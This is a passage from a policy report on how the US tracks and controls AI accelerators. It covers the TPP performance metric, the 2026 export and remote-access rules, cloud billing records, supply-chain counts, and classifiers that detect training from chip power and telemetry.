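Critics also doubt that the checks would work at scale. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that chips sit inside servers, often within several layers of infrastructure that outsiders can't see. A signed reply solves part of this problem because it identifies the chip no matter which server it is in. But every operator would have to configure its network correctly, and no published test has covered more than a few chips. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* replied that companies could choose the method that suits them,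 although under the June text Commerce could narrow that choice.

Industry groups also worry that foreign customers might distrust chips that report their location and buy from Huawei instead. A chip could reveal very little by delaying its reply on purpose, so that the timing proves it is in a permitted region but not where in that region. That may not reassure a customer who objects to any US tracking.

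The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on US competitiveness and other export-control powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the scheme. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. If Huawei sold enough chips abroad, the US government could stop requiring location checks on American chips.

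## US export licences: counting different makers' chips in one unit

A regulator needs a record of a chip's export to notice that the chip has stopped responding. US export rules create such records for some shipments. The rules use one unit, total processing performance (TPP), for every maker's chips, so the US government can add AMD's chips to Nvidia's without a key or software from either company.

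### How TPP works

TPP comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the chip controls of October 2022. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The 2 counts each multiplication and each addition separately, as makers' datasheets do. The datasheet speed of an H100 is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

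TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but 8-bit numbers are half as long, so its score is the same for both. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest score counts. Nvidia advertises twice the speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but the formula excludes this higher speed.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
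|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 10,700 | 2,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 36,900 | 7,400 |

The formula treats all makers' chips alike because every AI accelerator multiplies and adds. A TPU does this in a large grid of multipliers and a GPU in many smaller units, but a laboratory can test the top speed of both.

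TPP can also be summed across a shipment or a building. Licence applicants must state the total TPP of each item they want to export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In the Malaysian data centre from the earlier example, the B200s would supply 108 million TPP, the H100s 47.5 million, the AMD chips 50.2 million and the Huawei chips 19.3 million. The total, 225 million, equals the TPP of about 14,200 H100s.

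### What the unit leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic, but many jobs also depend on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. To write each word of a reply, a typical model reads all its parameters. If they take up 70 gigabytes, the shortest possible time per word is:

time per word = 70 GB ÷ memory bandwidth

That is 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 in the 2023 rule and only 15% of the H100's. The H20 can still generate a reply for a single user faster than an H100. The H100 is faster for training and for serving many users at once, because those tasks require far more arithmetic for each parameter read.

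TPP doesn't include the speed of the links between chips either. The 2022 rule had link speed as a criterion, and Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. The 2023 rule dropped that criterion, as Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) explains. Chipmakers could no longer easily avoid the controls by slowing the links, but an H800 and an H100 have the same TPP even though a large training run would be slower on H800s.

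Software affects the comparison too. An MI325X has 32% more TPP than an H200, yet it trained slightly more slowly in the two-server experiment by Hu and colleagues.

The choice of bit length can also make a chip look faster than it is for some jobs. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. Its 8-bit speed would give only 40,000, and a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers gets no benefit from the difference.

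### The January 2026 rule on licences for China

In January 2026, the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell some AI chips to China and began allowing case-by-case review. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) confirms that these limits still apply after the rule changes of November 2026.

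The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that fall within its limits. The MI325X is within 0.4% of the TPP limit and 8% of the bandwidth limit, so the bureau may have set both limits to include it. The B200 and the TPU v7 exceed both. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so a maker can't qualify by designing a new chip just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 under earlier rules.

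The exporter has to support its application with evidence on several points.

| What the exporter has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The chip's specifications are accurate | Tests by an independent US laboratory |
| China will get at most half as much TPP as US customers have received of the same chip | Shipment figures |
| The sale won't delay US orders or use factory capacity needed for them | The exporter's supply data |
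| Military and other banned users won't get access, even remotely | The buyer's checks on its customers |
| Who will rent the chips from China, Russia and six other places | A list from the buyer |
| The site is secure | A description of its physical security |

The laboratory tests are the part that works best across makers. The laboratory checks TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed, and it can test a representative sample from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale. The tests do not depend on any maker's security keys.

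The 50% cap is expressed in TPP, but it compares exports of each chip only with US deliveries of the same chip, so the TPP cancels out and the cap is half the number of chips delivered. If US customers have received 200,000 MI325Xs, for example, AMD could export up to 100,000 to China. Because each product has its own cap, the rule sets no limit on the total TPP that China can buy from all US makers.

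*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites researchers who estimate that Chinese companies could buy almost a million H200s under the rule. That would be about 16 billion TPP, and more than twice the number of chips of comparable quality that China's factories were expected to make in 2026. China's government may prevent sales on that scale. It has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips.

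Tang and Tran doubted that the US government could audit the conditions once the chips were in China. A buyer could move the chips to another site, or a shell company could hide the real user. The rule also bars cloud providers from giving models trained on the chips to users who weren't named in the application. But a trained model is a file, and copying it leaves no trace in shipping records.

The Federal Register notice estimates that the paperwork will take about half an hour per application, with 100 extra applications a year. Testing chips and investigating a buyer's customers would take much longer. Exporters also have to send chips from Taiwan through the United States for testing, which exposes the chips to a 25% tariff.

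### Monthly reports since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries the bureau considers unusually likely to be transit points for smuggling. Shipments to recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent company don't need a licence, but the exporter has to report each month's shipments.

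These reports list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other end users, the export category, the product name and model number, the TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026). The exporter must file by the first business day of the next month (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so the first reports were due on 1 December 2026.

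Suppose Google sent 5,000 TPU v7s to its own data centre in Singapore in December. The report would show 5,000 chips and about 185 million TPP. If Microsoft received 10,000 H100s there, another report would show 158 million TPP. The bureau could add the two figures without knowing the chips' designs.

The reports don't cover exports to every country. An ordinary customer in Germany can generally buy the same chips without a licence, so the exporter wouldn't have to file a report. The reports also don't have to include serial numbers. An inspector who found 10,000 H100s in Microsoft's building could confirm the number but couldn't tell from the report whether they were the same chips. Nvidia's own sales records could supply the serial numbers.

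Naming the parent company is useful only if the bureau knows which owners matter. A separate measure, the Affiliates Rule, would extend export restrictions to any foreign company in which restricted companies together own at least 50%. For example, a buyer owned 30% by one restricted company and 20% by another would face the same restrictions. The bureau has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 as part of a trade truce with China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

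### Chips that export records miss

Most AI chips do not appear in US export records because they stay in the United States. Epoch AI's customs figures suggest that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the country, so even perfect export records would cover little more than a quarter of the total.

Google and Amazon create a further gap because they design chips mainly for their own data centres. Their chips made up 30% of the computing power that the five largest makers shipped in spring 2026. If Google installs TPUs in Singapore, the monthly report lists Google as the recipient. A customer might start renting those TPUs six months later without any chips being transferred. The November rule deals with some of these rentals through a separate threshold of 12 million TPP.

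The US government claims authority over many chips made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with US technology can need a US licence, and still needs one after a foreign company builds it into a server. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this rule still applies worldwide. It therefore covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips from TSMC's factories. Other chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, are outside US control altogether. Huawei doesn't apply for US licences or send the bureau monthly reports when it sells them.

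The third gap is resale, which smugglers have allegedly exploited on a large scale. One example is the alleged $2.5 billion Super Micro diversion. A second investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. An executive there is suspected of playing a central part in diverting $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. In both cases, the servers allegedly went first to one of the five countries in the November rule and then to China.

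These are allegations, and the amounts could change as the cases proceed. At $25,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy 300,000 H100s, or 4.7 billion TPP. That is almost a third of the computing power in the million H200s that China might be able to buy legally.

If the allegations are true, a monthly report on the first sale could have been completely accurate, with a permitted buyer in a permitted country and the right quantity and TPP. Under the November rule, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore that has no US parent now needs a licence, so the bureau can question the buyer before the chips leave. But a company that intends to resell the chips illegally won't report the second sale, and detecting it would take an inspection or a location check.

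Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies rented many of those chips remotely, which appeared to be legal at the time, so a rise in imports doesn't prove that anyone is smuggling.

Records from the importing country could help separate the two. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing these disclosures with US export reports could reveal chips that arrived in Malaysia but never reached a data centre. If the requirement applied to all accelerators, the disclosures would also include Huawei's chips, which US records can't cover.

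### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors could avoid some of these gaps by counting chips at the factory. That count would include the TPUs and Trainiums that Google and Amazon never sell, as well as Nvidia chips that stay in the United States.

This is feasible because TSMC fabricates most makers' processors and also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten found no alternative of comparable scale. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre.

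Inspectors could also compare the suppliers' records. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose the memory makers delivered 5 million stacks for H100s, and the packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips. Those chips would contain 4.5 million stacks, so the plant would have to explain the other 500,000. They might be in storage or in faulty chips, or the plant might have left finished chips out of its report. The same check works for AMD's MI325X, which uses eight stacks per chip.

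TPP is harder to establish at this stage. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, knows how many chips it has made but may not know how fast they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons. A customer might lie about a chip's performance. The customer's contract might stop the foundry from analysing the design, and performance can be hard to work out from the design anyway. The customer could also hire another company to combine several modest chips into one fast product.

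The bureau therefore relies on the generation of manufacturing technology, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can confirm together. It had previously told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

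Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. They can overcome that presumption if the bureau has approved the chip's designer, if the designer meets the criteria for authorised status, or if an approved company vouches for the chip's characteristics. The bureau's *15 CFR Part 743* also requires foundries to file reports on chips they make for authorised designers.

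The November 2026 rule made these checks stricter. A foundry now needs a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers based in Israel, for example, can't qualify as authorised, so they need the bureau's approval.

This burdens companies that don't make AI accelerators. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to several Chinese and other designers while it reviewed them. Tom's Hardware noted that the presumption covers manufacturing technology that is about ten years old and common in phones, televisions and cars. Designers of ordinary chips made with this technology may have to document the chips' TPP to show that they aren't AI accelerators.

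### How far Huawei's supply chain escapes

Huawei largely avoids the factories that such a system would monitor. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's current Ascend processors, and other Chinese companies package them.

Inspectors at TSMC might once have seen some of Huawei's processors. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC's factory records correctly listed its customer but didn't show where the processors ended up.

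Huawei has depended more on foreign companies for memory. Its earlier chips used high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and the US government restricted exports of such memory to China in December 2024. Records from Samsung and SK Hynix could help estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei could build from its stockpiled memory. These records will be less useful as Huawei switches to Chinese supplies. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

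Huawei's suppliers have found manufacturing equipment the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it has never sold one to China. SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older ASML machines. Sales records for those machines could give a rough upper limit on SMIC's production, but they couldn't show how much of that capacity SMIC uses for Ascends or who buys the finished chips.

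A count at TSMC and the three memory makers would miss only about 3% of what the five largest chip makers ship, but that 3% is China's main source of AI computing power. The locations of SMIC's main factories are publicly known, so inspectors would know where to count Huawei's chips if China's government let them in.

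## The US remote access rule of November 2026: monitoring through cloud providers

A count at the factory or the border shows who received a chip but not who uses it later. Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents an H100 in Johor over the internet. The cloud provider's software assigns it a server, and the company uploads its program and data, then downloads the results. When the rental ends, the provider gives the server to another customer. The chip hasn't moved, so export reports, Fleet Intelligence and location checks would show no change.

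The rule that introduced monthly export reports on 19 November 2026 also requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. Cloud providers are responsible for much of the monitoring, and they already keep customer records for billing.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

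The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

Epoch AI's ownership figures give a rough idea of the scale. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. If rented chips had supplied a quarter of their total at that time:

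rented computing power = 1 million × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 330,000 H100-equivalents

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. According to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the alleged $7.5 billion diversion, also rents chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies.

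It is often unclear whether a Chinese developer rented its chips or smuggled them. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US bars exports of those chips to China, but the companies may have rented them abroad.

### Who needs a licence

A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a licence when a shipment meets five conditions.

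| Condition | What meets it |
|---|---|
| Product | Advanced AI chips under US export controls, servers that contain them, and related software and technology |
| Destination | A data centre anywhere outside the United States |
| Customers | Companies based in Macau, China or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, or with an ultimate parent there |
| Amount | Access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the summed performance of the chips |
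| Knowledge | The exporter knows of the use, or is aware that it is very likely |

The threshold applies to how much computing power restricted companies can use at a data centre, not to the data centre's size. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that all their rentals at a site count together. If so, twelve Chinese start-ups renting just over a million TPP each at one site would together exceed the threshold.

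Rentals at different sites also count together if the data centres are linked. Holland & Knight describes linked data centres as separate sites connected physically or digitally so that they operate as a single pool. A provider that rented a Chinese company 8 million TPP in Johor and 6 million in Jakarta, and ran them as one system, would exceed the threshold.

The rule still applies after delivery. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips do not move. The duty to get that licence can fall on an operator who had no part in importing the chips. Exporters who ship without a licence must therefore warn their buyers about this duty, according to the National Law Review.

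WilmerHale found that this part of the rule does not exempt US companies. Google can send TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but it would need one to rent ByteDance more than 12 million TPP there.

Data centres that already rent out this much to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. The bureau will decide each application individually. Operators who continue without a licence risk losing access to future chip exports.

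An exporter that wants to show it didn't know of a restricted use has to obtain evidence of the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must establish whether companies or people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The National Law Review explained that this is meant to catch Chinese companies that create foreign spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

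The bureau now says that an older control, from 2023, has always required a licence if a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese customer renting 100 million of the 225 million TPP in the Malaysian data centre from the earlier examples would be below that limit but far above the new one.

The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people, if the exporter reports the arrangement and the system does nothing else. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exclusion doesn't extend to systems with generative models. A company such as ByteDance could switch rented accelerators from recommendations to training a language model without changing its customer record, so checking whether the exclusion applies requires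 evidence of what the chips compute.

### Adding up chips from several makers

Because the threshold is measured in TPP, it applies to every maker's chips in the same way. The National Law Review calculated that it takes 758 Nvidia H100s, 334 B200s or 574 AMD MI325Xs to exceed 12 million TPP. For Google's TPU v7, the number is about 326.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 accelerators in the Malaysian data centre.

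| Chips rented | TPP (millions) | Running total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Nvidia B200s | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 200 Nvidia H100s | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 150 AMD MI325Xs | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| 100 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 1.2 | 12.9 |

Nvidia's chips alone come to less than three-quarters of the threshold. Adding AMD's chips brings the total to just below it, so the total reaches the threshold only if Huawei's chips also count.

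The licence requirement applies only to products subject to US export rules, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. A data centre that contained only chips not subject to those rules would therefore never need a licence. It is less clear whether such chips count towards the aggregate TPP of a mixed data centre. WilmerHale define aggregate TPP as the sum of "all of the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group", which could include any chip that is fast enough.

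The rule's stated purpose supports a narrower reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop restricted companies from using "advanced computing power based on U.S. technology", and there is no obvious reason to count a chip made without that technology toward the total. On this reading, the customer in the example has 11.7 million TPP and the data centre needs no licence.

However, Huawei's chips may not be clearly outside US jurisdiction. In May 2025, the bureau warned that using Ascend 910 chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on US technology to make them. If the bureau took the same view under this rule, the Ascend chips would count. Until the bureau settles the point, a cautious operator would include them. Companies can ask for clarification in their comments on the rule, due in January 2027.

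### What a provider's bill shows

A cloud provider needs certain facts about each rental to charge for it. The bill or the records behind it typically contain:

- the customer's account, contact details and means of payment
- the type of server, which determines the model and number of accelerators
- the data centre or region
- the times when each server started and stopped

From these records, the provider can calculate the TPP that a customer has at any moment. It needs the start and stop times because the total chip-hours on a bill don't show how many chips the customer had at once. A customer who rents 700 H100s for 30 days uses 504,000 chip-hours and stays below the threshold. A customer who rents 1,400 for 15 days uses the same number of chip-hours but has 22 million TPP during the rental.

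Billing records don't depend on a chip maker's keys or drivers. The provider's own control system starts the servers and records the times, whether the chip is a TPU, an Ascend or an H100. A customer who moves a program from Nvidia's chips to AMD's gets a different server type on the bill, but the provider can still calculate the TPP. Using a new compiler or a different kernel doesn't change the record. The records therefore pass both the maker test and the program test, as long as the provider is honest.

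Billing records are less informative for some kinds of sale. A customer who leases a whole building may pay a flat monthly fee, though the contract should list the equipment. A customer who sends questions to a finished model usually pays by the amount of text processed, so the bill doesn't show how many chips the provider used.

Bills also don't show who owns the customer. An account might belong to a Singapore-registered company that has a parent in Beijing but pays with a Singapore bank card. The provider would have to look up the owners in company registers and ask for documents, and some countries' registers don't show who ultimately owns a company. The ownership check is therefore the weakest part of the scheme, though the technical records are good.

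### Customers and chips that providers miss

A customer can stay under the threshold by splitting its work among providers. If a Chinese company rents 5 million TPP from each of three providers, it has 15 million in total, but each provider sees only a third. The sites might count as linked if the customer's own software combined them, but the providers would have little way to know. The rule requires data centres and exporters to keep records of their customer checks, which the bureau can request. To find the split, the bureau would have to collect records from all three providers and match the customer's names and owners across them.

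A developer can easily split user requests or separate experiments among three sites, but a single large training run is harder to divide between distant sites. Even one rental just below the threshold is useful, though, because 750 H100s running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed could do the 10^25 operations in the EU's threshold in a little over six months.

Intermediaries can hide the user. A reseller in Thailand might rent 1,000 H100s and pass the access on to a company in Shanghai, and the provider's bill would name only the reseller. The rule covers indirect access. It also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies it with one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In practice, the provider has to ask resellers who their customers are and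 decide whether to believe the answers.

Companies that run their own data centres have no cloud provider to check them, so for Chinese companies the US government relies on export licences instead. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, wherever they are, have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia therefore still needs a licence to obtain these chips legally.

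The gap is wider for monitoring AI developers in general. Google uses millions of its own TPUs for its models. It may track which teams use them, but it has no outside customer to bill, and no other company holds a copy of the records. A monitoring scheme based on cloud providers would therefore work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, but poorly for Google.

Clouds built entirely on Chinese chips are also largely beyond the rule's reach in practice. Their operators keep the same kinds of billing records as other providers, but the US government has little power to demand them. Its main leverage is control over the supply of future chips, which doesn't affect a provider that buys only from Huawei. If Huawei could make enough Ascends to supply data centres abroad, Chinese customers could move to those data centres, and the move would be easier if porting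 software to Ascends took less work.

The US government can also pressure host countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

### Costs and objections

The Holland & Knight lawyers expect a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters and cloud providers, but give no figure. A rough calculation suggests that the checks are cheap compared with the hardware. If an operator with 10,000 accelerators has 200 business customers, and each ownership check takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, the checks would cost $400,000. At $25,000 each, the accelerators would have cost $250 million, so the checks would add less than 0.2%. A small provider with many customers would pay more relative to its hardware costs.

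Losing customers could cost much more. An operator that rents a third of its building to Chinese companies must get a licence, reduce those rentals or find new customers by February. Breaking the rules is also expensive. In February 2026, the bureau fined the equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million for illegal exports, which was twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026).

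Some lawyers doubt that the bureau has the legal power to regulate rentals. As WilmerHale pointed out, the bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it hasn't become law.

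The bureau answers that it controls the chips and what buyers do with them, and that the new requirement extends existing controls. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since export licences have long depended on how the buyer will use a product, but it is weaker for chips that a foreign company imported legally years ago and now rents to a new customer. WilmerHale also noted that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licences due within 90 days would lift.

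Companies have a more immediate complaint about the older 50% test. They built data centres in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers when renting appeared legal, and the bureau now advises those that broke the 2023 control to report themselves. The bureau argues that this control always covered exports "for an entity" in China, including chips that such a company mainly uses from abroad. Companies understandably read the control differently, given the bureau's earlier advice on cloud services.

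Another objection is that the threshold is too low. It is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that an earlier US rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence. But the earlier figure applied to shipments, while the new one applies only to access by restricted companies. A higher threshold would spare more providers but also let a customer rent more from each one without a licence.

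### Rentals inside the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, because the chips there haven't been exported. The National Law Review's analysis implies that a Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule.

Earlier US proposals would have filled part of this gap. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In September 2024, it proposed regular reports from the developers of the largest models and the owners of the largest clusters, which would have included companies with their own data centres. The department hadn't finalised either proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI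 reporting requirements.

The Biden administration's last attempt was the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published the same month. In it, the bureau limited chip exports by country and told companies that rent out computing power to watch for warning signs among their customers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

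## Recognising training from power, memory and network activity

Workload classification infers what a chip is doing from measurements such as power draw, without reading the customer's code or data. It could reveal that a customer has switched rented chips from recommending videos to training a language model, which a cloud provider's bill can't show.

### The rhythm of training

Each training step has four parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate gradients, the adjustments to each parameter that would reduce the errors. The chips then exchange gradients so that every copy of the model gets the same correction. Finally, they update the parameters. The developer also periodically saves the model in case a fault interrupts the run.

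During training in a large cluster, power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, estimate that this cycle repeats about once per second. Power also dips briefly when the chips update the model's weights, because memory speed limits this step and the arithmetic units do little work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the clearest sign of training.

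Serving follows the users' requests. The software adds and removes requests after every word or word fragment, so power fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

| Measurement | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Power | High for days or weeks, with a regular dip | Varies with demand |
| Chip memory | Parameters, gradients and intermediate results | Parameters and current requests |
| Network between servers | Gradients at every step | Requests, replies and some intermediate results |
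| Storage | Regular saving of the whole model | Mostly loading the model at the start |

Training can create far more network traffic than serving a model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters produces 800 gigabytes of gradients per step, at two bytes per parameter, while a 1,000-word reply takes up about 6 kilobytes. Serving a model split between servers also creates heavy traffic, but that traffic doesn't include gradients.

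### Classifiers that use the chip's own readings

Researchers trained early classifiers on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains records from a university cluster. According to Ansari, the classifiers used power, network traffic and the activity of the chips' cores and memory to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The cluster's accelerators were Nvidia V100s, so the experiment couldn't test other makers' chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud providers could probably classify important workloads from data they largely already had.

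Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. They read nine counters every second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, and summarised each 30-second window in figures such as average power and how regularly power varied. A set of 400 decision trees then voted on whether the chip was training a model. Across 1,404 runs of 162 programs, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

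They also tested whether a classifier built on some chips worked on others.

| Chips used to build the classifier | Chips used to test it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPU models | The ninth | 100% in eight of the nine tests, above 99% for the B200 |
| One data-centre model | Another data-centre model | Consistently above 90% |
| One consumer model | A data-centre model | Often below 50% |

A classifier built on varied chips therefore worked well on an unfamiliar one. But all nine chip models share Nvidia's counters and much of its software, so moving to an AMD chip would be a bigger change than moving from an A100 to a B200. It seems no one has published a test of this. AMD's tools supply most of the same readings, but Google's and Amazon's main tools leave out power, an important input for the classifier.

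A classifier that is 98.2% accurate can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. This one caught about 99% of the windows with training and wrongly flagged about 3% of those without it. If 100 chips out of 10,000 were secretly training, one round of readings would flag about 99 of them and about 300 of the other chips. Repeating the readings would help only partly, because a program mistaken for training once may be mistaken for it every time.

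The readings are most useful to a cloud provider checking its customers. A regulator checking the provider would have to trust the provider not to alter the readings.

Some customers will also try to disguise training. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of cases where the disguise was new to it. When the disguised job ran on several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6%. That is encouraging for monitoring large models, which need many chips, although the biggest tests used only eight.

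### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for a method that would work even if the operator had altered both the server and the chip's firmware. They sent puzzles to Nvidia T4 and H100 chips and timed the answers. Three kinds of puzzle occupied the chip's computing units, so the answers took longer when the chip was also running a language model.

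The fourth puzzle tests memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiment, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved.

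These puzzles show whether a chip is busy, but not whether it is training or serving. The team didn't calculate error rates. The three computing puzzles used noticeable amounts of power and slowed the chip's normal work. The memory test had almost no effect on power use or normal work, but it took up three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would suit a chip the operator has declared idle better than one in use.

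Other makers' chips also read their own memory faster than they read the server's, so the memory test should in principle work on them. Engineers would have to rewrite the puzzles, which are written in Nvidia's CUDA, and measure normal response times for each chip. They would also need a larger block of data for an AMD MI325X, which has 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Current probes and power meters

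An inspector who installs a separate sensor doesn't have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to measure the magnetic field produced by the current. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs to distinguish training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. They took 10 million readings per second, but accuracy hardly changed with 1/256 as many, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

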